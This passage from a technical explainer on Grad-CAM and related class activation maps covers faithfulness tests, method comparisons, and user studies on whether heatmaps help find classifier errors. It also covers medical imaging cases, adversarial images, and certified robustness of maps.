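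Finer-CAM removes features that a class shares with the classes most similar to it. It changes the target score rather than the weighting rule, so it can be combined with any of these methods.

### The original occlusion check

Comparing a map with the results of occlusion is a more direct test. Selvaraju and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the two for 2,510 images from the Pascal VOC 2007 validation set.

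| Map | Rank correlation with occlusion |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than earlier methods. Grad-CAM had a higher correlation than c-MWP, CAM and guided backpropagation, but all the correlations were low. For comparison, Grad-CAM reached 0.60 in the paper's test on a model that answers questions about images.

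An average correlation of 0.25 can describe very different maps. If a map agreed perfectly with occlusion on the strongest tenth of positions and was unrelated to it everywhere else, the correlation would be about 0.27. That map would still be useful, because most parts of an image have little effect on the score and their ranking is largely noise. But weak agreement across the whole image could give a similar correlation, and then the brightest spot would be a poor guide to which region affected the score most.

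Coarse resolution also lowers faithfulness scores. *NObSP* (2026) found that all the class activation methods it tested scored near zero on a pixel-level measure, so it masks patches instead, 32 pixels wide for images of at least 224 pixels.

Grad-CAM's channel weights are equivalent to CAM's wherever CAM applies, so the gap between the two methods must come from the ReLU or from the use of different networks.

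### Deletion and insertion

Deletion tests remove pixels or patches in the order the map ranks them, starting with the highest, and record the network's confidence in the class after each step. A good map ranks the important regions first, so confidence should fall early and the area under the confidence curve should be small. Insertion tests start from an empty or blurred image and restore regions in the same order, so the area should be large.

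The first example shows that deletion can detect the averaging error. If we delete the two active positions in the order given by the Grad-CAM map, the score stays at 4 after the first deletion and falls to 0 after the second. If we use HiResCAM's order, the score falls to 0 after the first deletion. When we plot the score against the number of deletions and join the points with straight lines, the area under the curve is 75% of the maximum for Grad-CAM and 25% for HiResCAM.

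On real images, the result depends on what replaces the deleted part. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested this in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* with a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They replaced patches with very dark or very bright values or with the image's lowest intensity. They also used attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's calculation. The table shows some of their results, where lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores are better for insertion.

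| Order of removal | Deletion, dark patches | Deletion, attention masking | Insertion, attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 | 0.637 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 | 0.583 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 | 0.621 |

With dark patches, random removal did almost as well as the best map and slightly better than HiResCAM, probably because the patches were unlike anything in the training images and disrupted the network wherever they were. The differences were much larger with attention masking, but convolutional networks have no equally clean way to remove a patch.

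Grad-CAM clearly beat HiResCAM under attention masking. This does not contradict the proof, which covers a convolutional network with one fully connected layer at the end, because the network tested here has attention layers after the patch features. Each patch feature also mixes in information from other patches, so removing a patch from the image is not the same as removing its feature from the last layer. The network was only 57% accurate on 116 test samples. The result is a good reason not to assume that HiResCAM is better on transformers.

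Another approach is to retrain the network on images without the highlighted pixels, so that it adapts to the gaps. Poolpol and colleagues cite a study by Hooker and colleagues in which several methods did little better than random rankings on this test. However, the retrained network may use different evidence, so the test no longer explains the original network.

### Which method comes out ahead

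Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 differ on which method performs best. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) proposes its own method but also compares several older ones. In the "Pixel Value" version of its test, Grad-CAM had a better (lower) deletion score, at 0.250, than LayerCAM (0.266), Grad-CAM++ (0.268) and Finer-CAM (0.347). It also outperformed these three on insertion.

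Small changes to the test procedure can reverse the ranking of methods. In the same paper, KPCA-CAM, another variant, had the lowest insertion score of the older methods in this version of the test, at 0.612. In a second version, labelled "% Value", it had the highest, at 0.825, compared with 0.816 for Grad-CAM.

Finer-CAM's poor result is less damaging than it looks, because the method is designed to leave features shared by similar classes dark. If a blue body raises the score for two similar birds, deleting it lowers confidence in the right one, even though Finer-CAM doesn't highlight it. In their own tests, Zhang and colleagues found that their change had almost no effect on deletion scores, which went from 0.079 to 0.076 on a dataset of 525 bird species and stayed at 0.024 on the one with 200. They argue that a full deletion curve is the wrong test for small distinguishing details.

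The evidence on Score-CAM is mixed. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, finds it more faithful than most other class activation methods, but with inconsistent results across networks. On a set of chest X-rays, *CF-CAM* reports a worse deletion score for Score-CAM (0.617) than for Grad-CAM++ (0.587). Eshghi and colleagues reviewed 57 papers on class activation methods and describe the evaluation of these methods as fragmented. Results like these make the slower methods hard to justify as a default.

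Some tests also favour certain kinds of map. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion tends to favour broad maps, at least for networks that segment images. A related test keeps only the highlighted region and measures how far confidence drops. Opti-CAM optimizes its channel weights for the network's output on such a masked image. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tuned it to achieve a low drop, yet its norm ratio for the unseen strip was 32.7%, higher than Grad-CAM's. Keeping unseen pixels does not lower confidence, so a map can do well on this test and still highlight them.

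### What a falling score establishes

When covering a region lowers the score, it is hard to tell whether the missing content or the cover itself caused the fall, as Wang and colleagues point out. To help separate the two, we can cover a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image, and repeat the test using a blur, a plain colour and a patch from another image. If the score falls much more for the highlighted region than for the other region with every type of cover, the cover itself is unlikely to explain the fall.

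A region may have contributed to the score even if covering it leaves the score unchanged, because another region can be enough to produce the same score. Covering one patch at a time misses this, whereas deletion covers more and more of the image and eventually covers both regions.

For the arithmetic after the last feature maps, a proof that a method is faithful is stronger than any experiment. Draelos and Carin argue that only a proof can establish faithfulness, but theirs does not cover the convolutional layers, which determine the pixels behind each activation, or networks with several fully connected layers. In those cases, changing the image is the more informative test.

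A first check for the boat on the lake needs only four runs of the network: the original photograph, one with the water replaced, one with the hull replaced, and one with both replaced. Suppose the scores for "boat" are 10, 4, 9 and 1. Replacing the water lowers the score by 6 and replacing the hull by only 1, so a map that highlights mainly the hull is misleading. Replacing both lowers it by 9, more than the sum of the separate effects. The hull therefore matters more when the water is gone, which a single heatmap cannot show.

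## Using the maps to find out why a model errs

When a classifier makes a mistake, a heatmap can suggest which part of the image caused it. This remains a hypothesis until someone changes the image or the training data and the network's outputs change as expected. Selvaraju and colleagues traced a gender bias this way, but later studies found that people often can't tell from a heatmap whether the prediction is right.

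### From a wrong answer to a tested cause

Suppose the boat classifier labels a photograph of a heron on a lake "boat". A sound investigation has five steps:

1. Compute a map for the predicted class, "boat", and another for the correct class, "heron".
2. Do the same for many images, including some that the network classifies correctly.
3. State a hypothesis about the cue, for example that open water raises the score for "boat".
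4. Add the cue to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, and record how the scores change.
5. If the training data are at fault, correct them, retrain the network, and test it on images in which the cue and the class don't go together.

Selvaraju and colleagues applied the first step to photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified, using Guided Grad-CAM images for the predicted and the correct class. They attribute some of the errors to ambiguities in ImageNet's labels and conclude that seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations. This conclusion is too strong without the fourth step, because people can think of a plausible reason for almost any highlighted region. The coarse maps are also safer for comparing two classes, since the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM hardly depends on the class.

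The second step guards against reading too much into one picture. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a guide for judging explanations in medicine, recommends comparing true and false positives and negatives, and warns that correct and incorrect predictions may have the same main contributing features. If a network relies on water, its maps will highlight water both in boats it classifies correctly and in herons it misclassifies. The herons it classifies correctly are more informative, because the hypothesis gains support if most of them stand on grass.

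The images also have to contain the suspected cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) advise computing the map on such images for the class that the cue accompanied in training. For example, if the suspected cue for "heron" is water, a "heron" map of a bird in a meadow can't show whether the model relies on it.

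For the fourth step, they define a "spurious score". It is the probability that adding the cue switches the prediction to class $j$, given that the network predicted some other class before:

$$P\big(\text{prediction is } j \text{ with the cue} \;\big|\; \text{prediction is not } j \text{ without it}\big)$$

If putting water behind the main object changes the network's label to "boat" in 90 out of 100 photographs, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues count a network as relying on a cue if the score is above 0.85, and as not relying on it if the score is below 0.1 for every class. Putting grass behind the same objects serves as a control. The test doesn't require a heatmap, but a heatmap is useful for choosing which cue to test.

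### The doctor and nurse classifier

Selvaraju and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 network to distinguish doctors from nurses. The training and validation images were the 250 most relevant results for each word from a popular image search engine. The network did well on the validation images but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set in which genders were balanced across the two classes.

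The Grad-CAM maps showed that the network had used people's faces and hairstyles. It had misclassified several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors because 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues then added images of female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Test accuracy rose to 90%. In the example images, the new maps covered a doctor's white coat and stethoscope and a nurse's short sleeves.

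A count of the training images would have revealed the imbalance, but not whether the network used it. A classifier that looked only at gender would be right for 78% of the doctors and 93% of the nurses in the search results, or 85.5% on average. On a test set with equally many men and women in each class, it would be right half the time. The network was right 82% of the time on such a set, so it must have used other cues as well. Even if it made no mistakes on male doctors and female nurses, it must have classified 64% of the female doctors and male nurses correctly.

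To find the imbalance by counting, someone also has to think of counting gender. Search results for "doctor" and "nurse" may differ in many ways, such as age, background and pose. A map that highlights the face narrows the possibilities, but a face also shows age, glasses and make-up. The errors point to gender more specifically than the maps do, and anyone could have found that pattern by sorting the misclassified photographs. So the maps helped link the gender imbalance to the network's behaviour, but they didn't reveal the bias on their own.

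The retraining is the best evidence in the experiment, since accuracy improved as the hypothesis predicted. It isn't conclusive, because the new photographs may have differed from the old ones in more than gender. Retraining with the same number of new images but the old gender balance would have separated the effect of gender balance from the effect of other differences. Separate accuracy figures for male and female doctors and nurses, or test images in which only the face or only the clothing had changed, would also have done this.

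### Do heatmaps help people find errors?

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether visualizations help people other than the researchers decide which network to trust. They showed 54 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers visualizations from AlexNet and VGG-16 for the same photograph. VGG-16 is more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 on Pascal VOC against 69.20 for AlexNet, but the study used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability on a scale from −2 to +2, where +1 meant that VGG-16 was "slightly more reliable". The average rating was +1.00 with guided backpropagation and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

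Most of this preference appeared even without Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation gives nearly the same image for every class, so the workers were very unlikely to be responding to better evidence for the class. Perhaps they preferred the cleaner picture that guided backpropagation gives with VGG's small filters. The study used only one pair of networks, so it can't separate the effect of a network's reliability from the effect of a neater picture. The workers also never saw a wrong prediction, so this study, like the one in which people named the class that an image explained, didn't show whether anyone could use the pictures to catch a mistake.

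Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this directly in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. They showed 320 lay users photographs, each with the label a ResNet-34 had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Most groups of users also saw one kind of explanation. The photographs were divided equally among correctly classified images, misclassified images, and adversarial images, which the network got wrong because of changes too small to notice easily.

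| Shown in addition to the confidence score | Correct answers, ImageNet (%) | Correct answers, dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Map from Extremal Perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Map from a salient-object detector | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar training images of the predicted class | 76.08 | 57.20 |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the class score on their own. The salient-object detector marks the most conspicuous object and has no access to the classifier, so its map can't explain the decision. It still did about as well as Grad-CAM. Since two thirds of the labels were wrong, a user who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, and all the dog results look poor by comparison.

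Heatmaps did better on ordinary photographs. When the adversarial images were left out and the rest were weighted by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet, people who saw only a confidence score answered 84.79% correctly, and people who saw a heatmap answered up to 88.77% correctly. Accepting every label above a fixed confidence, with no person involved, gave 80.79%. But the salient-object maps also helped, so at least part of the gain doesn't come from information about the classifier. On dog breeds, which few lay users know well, people with heatmaps did worse than the fixed confidence threshold.

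Nguyen and colleagues observed that heatmaps often just cover the main object, whether the label is right or wrong. If a bee-eater is labelled "lorikeet", a heatmap covering the bird doesn't reveal the error, but three photographs of lorikeets can, because they show a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks. Among 11 machine learning experts, the five given Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 68.00% accuracy and the six given similar images averaged 76.67%. The groups are too small for a firm comparison, but the difference is in the same direction as among lay users on ImageNet.

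They also checked whether maps that locate the object well are more useful to people. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation between a map's IoU with the hand-drawn box and users' accuracy was 0.22. For the dog breeds it was negligible.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran studies with 50 participants each and left out the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its Grad-CAM map and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw the maps for four classes and tried to identify the correct class and the class the network had predicted. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time for each.

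| Grad-CAM, percentage of cases | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the prediction correct | 72.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 55.2 |
| Picked the correct class | 71.2 | 26.4 | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| Picked the predicted class | 69.2 | 53.6 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

Participants believed two thirds of the wrong bird predictions, nearly as many as the right ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. When the network was wrong, participants identified its choice about half the time but identified the correct class no more often than by guessing. The maps gave them some information about what the network had chosen and almost none about whether it was right. A map can have this effect even when it soundly explains the class score.

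*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales. This criticism concerns methods that compare images with learned examples, and it matters less when people simply choose among four maps. A more serious limitation is that Kim and colleagues' participants were not bird experts. Experts might have noticed that a map covered an unusual part of the bird.

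Finding an unknown cue is harder than judging one prediction. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some classifiers relied on an artificial cue, and half of the conditions included a warning that such cues might exist. The participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none:

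- SmoothGrad maps, which average the plain gradient over noisy copies of the image.
- Scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept chosen in advance affects a class.
- The training images with the most influence on the prediction.

On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), the median rating for a classifier with the artificial cue was 4 without an explanation. Among people who had not been warned, it was 3 with each of the three explanations. The explanations made people more cautious, but their median rating was still not a rejection. Among people who had been warned, only the TCAV group's median fell to 2. The study did not include Grad-CAM, so its results apply to Grad-CAM only by analogy.

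In separate tests without participants, four pixel-level methods marked a visible hospital tag on X-rays when the network relied on it. They also tended to mark the tag when the network did not rely on it, which would cause false alarms. The methods did not reliably reveal a network's reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. A blur has no outline or distinct location, so a coarse map would probably not show it reliably either.

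*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation on this task. However, the measure could detect information in an explanation that a person would not notice.

Newer studies do not always test error-finding. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants see a heatmap from Grad-CAM or one of three other methods, along with the image masked to match, and pick the object's name from a list. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate whether plain-gradient maps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. Trust is a doubtful goal by itself, because Kim and colleagues' participants trusted many wrong predictions.

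### Chest X-rays

Some medical image sets contain cues that nobody planted. Suppose hospital A contributes 1,000 chest X-rays, 300 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B contributes 1,000 with only 20. A network that recognizes only the hospital will give every patient from A the same high score and every patient from B the same low one. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without at random from the pooled images, and count a tie as half, the network ranks the sick patient higher 76% of the time, even though it does no better than chance within either hospital.

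In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to study how well such networks carry over from one hospital system to another. With CAM, they found that the network was picking up cues specific to the hospital. The maps work well here because a radiologist can see at once that a bright spot outside the lungs has nothing to do with pneumonia. Testing the network at a hospital that supplied no training images then shows how much relying on such cues hurts its performance.

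Some cues of this kind have no specific location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. If a scanner changes contrast or noise across the whole image, the map may cover the hip and nobody will suspect a problem. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes how, during the COVID-19 pandemic, DeGrave and colleagues examined X-ray classifiers using saliency maps together with generative networks, which produce altered images. Altered images can reveal an effect that has no clear location.

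A network can also misclassify an image when its map is in the right place. *A Curriculum Learning Strategy to Enhance the Accuracy of Classification* reports that a network confused nodules (small round spots) with consolidations (areas where fluid or tissue replaces the air in the lung), even though its class activation maps looked well placed on the diseased area. For such mistakes, the difference between the maps for the two diseases is likely to be more informative than either map alone.

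Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven heatmap methods with human experts at locating disease on chest X-rays. According to the summary in *AutoSIGHT* (2025), Grad-CAM did better than the other six, but all seven did quite poorly against the experts. This limits how far a doctor can rely on the map to locate disease, but it doesn't show whether the maps or the networks were at fault.

In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps from a chest X-ray classifier. They judged that 93% focused completely or partly on the lungs or chest, noticed attention to artifacts in 9%, and rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 predictions were correct, so the review can't show whether wrong predictions have less plausible maps. The 9% are still worth checking, because the network may have reached the right answer by relying on the artifact. Covering the artifact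 and recomputing the classifier's score would test this.

Evidence that heatmaps improve doctors' decisions is thin. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists read 912 lung CT images first without Grad-CAM and then with it, and that their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% while their reading time fell by about 25%. But they had already seen every image once before the heatmap appeared, which may explain part of both improvements. The heatmap also showed where the model had detected a possible tumour, and marking that location or just labelling the image "suspicious" might have helped as much.

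*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, summarizes a study of 35 neurosurgeons that separated these effects better, though it used brain MRI scans and SmoothGrad. The surgeons read 25 scans and were right in 82.5% of cases on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The conditions again came in a fixed order, which if anything would have favoured the heatmap.

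The review rated only eight studies (15.7% of its sample) as having a low risk of bias. One of them surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for understandability and trust, but it did not test whether the explanations improved their decisions. Another, *GANterfactual*, used altered X-rays as explanations. Its 118 participants, who were not medical experts, understood and trusted these more than two kinds of heatmap. This fits the procedure above, because an altered image shows the viewer a change that affects the network's answer. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, another review, warns that heatmaps may mark regions that correlate with a label but are not valid evidence of disease. It advises treating heatmaps as decision support, not as proof of safety.

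### A cat with a probability near zero

The displayed map need not reflect how strongly the network supports a class, although the reasoning so far assumes that it does. Selvaraju and colleagues showed this with a photograph of a dog and a cat, to which VGG-16 gave a probability of 0.4 for "boxer" and 0.2 for "tiger cat". They altered the photograph imperceptibly so that the network predicted "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. "Boxer" fell to $1.1 \times 10^{-20}$ and "tiger cat" to $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$. The Grad-CAM maps for the two animals still covered the right animals, while those for "airliner" and "space shuttle" seemed to highlight the background.

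Selvaraju and colleagues take this as a sign that Grad-CAM is fairly robust to adversarial noise. Their reading is plausible because Grad-CAM uses the class score before the softmax, and a tiny probability means only that another score is much higher. Here, the probabilities imply that the "airliner" score is about 37 higher than the "tiger cat" score. If the attack had only raised the "airliner" score, all the evidence for the cat could still be there, and a map of it would be correct.

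The attack also changed the score of at least one of the two animals. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the score for "boxer" was 0.7 above the one for "tiger cat" in the original photograph and 8.7 below it after the attack. How much each score moved can't be determined from the probabilities alone.

The other reading is that scaling the map for display hides the loss of support. The small cat and dog network makes this easy to see. Its ear channel has an activation of 4 at the top left, and the Grad-CAM map for "cat" has a peak of 3 there. If an attack reduces the activation to 0.04 and leaves the collar alone, the maps before scaling are

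$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.03 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The score for "cat" falls from 2 to −0.97 and its probability from 0.73 to 0.05. Dividing each map by its own maximum makes the two heatmaps identical.

The map for "tiger cat" correctly shows where the cat is, but on its own it is misleading about why the network answered "airliner", because it looks just like the map of a network that recognized the cat. Printing the map's largest value before scaling, for both the original and the altered photograph, would show how much of the support for "tiger cat" remained. Someone investigating the error should also put the maps for both classes on a common scale.

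### Manipulated maps and certificates

An attacker can also target the map itself. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier attacks that change an image imperceptibly so that the network still classifies it correctly but the map becomes nonsensical.

Manipulating the network is more worrying for an auditor, because it can affect every image. Heo and colleagues (2019) trained networks to display misleading maps, while Viering and colleagues (2019) produced such maps by altering a network's weights and architecture directly. Both methods aim to change what the map highlights while keeping the classifications much as they were. The attack by Lerma and Lucas, which adds the same term to every class score, shows why these two goals needn't conflict. A supplier could use such manipulation to hide a bias like the one in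 the doctor and nurse classifier. The fourth step of the procedure gives some protection, because it involves changing a face or a coat and checking the prediction without using the map.

Gu and colleagues offer a guarantee against small changes to the image. Their algorithm, CORGI, certifies that the $k$ highest positions of a class activation map stay the same $k$ positions as long as no pixel value changes by more than $\delta$. It first computes a lower and an upper limit for every activation in the last feature maps over all such images. For the channel weights (3, −1), suppose the ear activation at one position lies between 3.8 and 4.2 and the collar activation between 0 and 0.1. The map's value there is at least 3 · 3.8 − 0.1 = 11.3 and at most 3 · 4.2 − 0 = 12.6. If $L_p$ and $U_p$ are these limits at position $p$, and $T$ is the set of the $k$ highest positions in the original map,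 the certificate holds when

$$\min_{p \in T} L_p \;\ge\; \max_{p \notin T} U_p$$

A search by repeated halving then finds the largest $\delta$ for which the algorithm can confirm this.

They tested it on 48 × 48 pixel images of traffic signs, using a network with four small convolutional layers. For the 15 highest-ranked positions on a "no entry" sign, the certified $\delta$ was 0.0009. An attack with $\delta = 0.002$ left 14 of the 15 in place, and one with $\delta = 0.07$ left only three. On average, the certified values were four to five times smaller than the smallest successful attacks they found.

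If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is 1/255 (0.0039), and the certified change is about a quarter of that. No other 8-bit image is that close to the original, so this particular certificate has little practical use yet. The certificate also applies to the network's weights as they are, so a network trained to highlight the wrong region could have its misleading map certified as stable.
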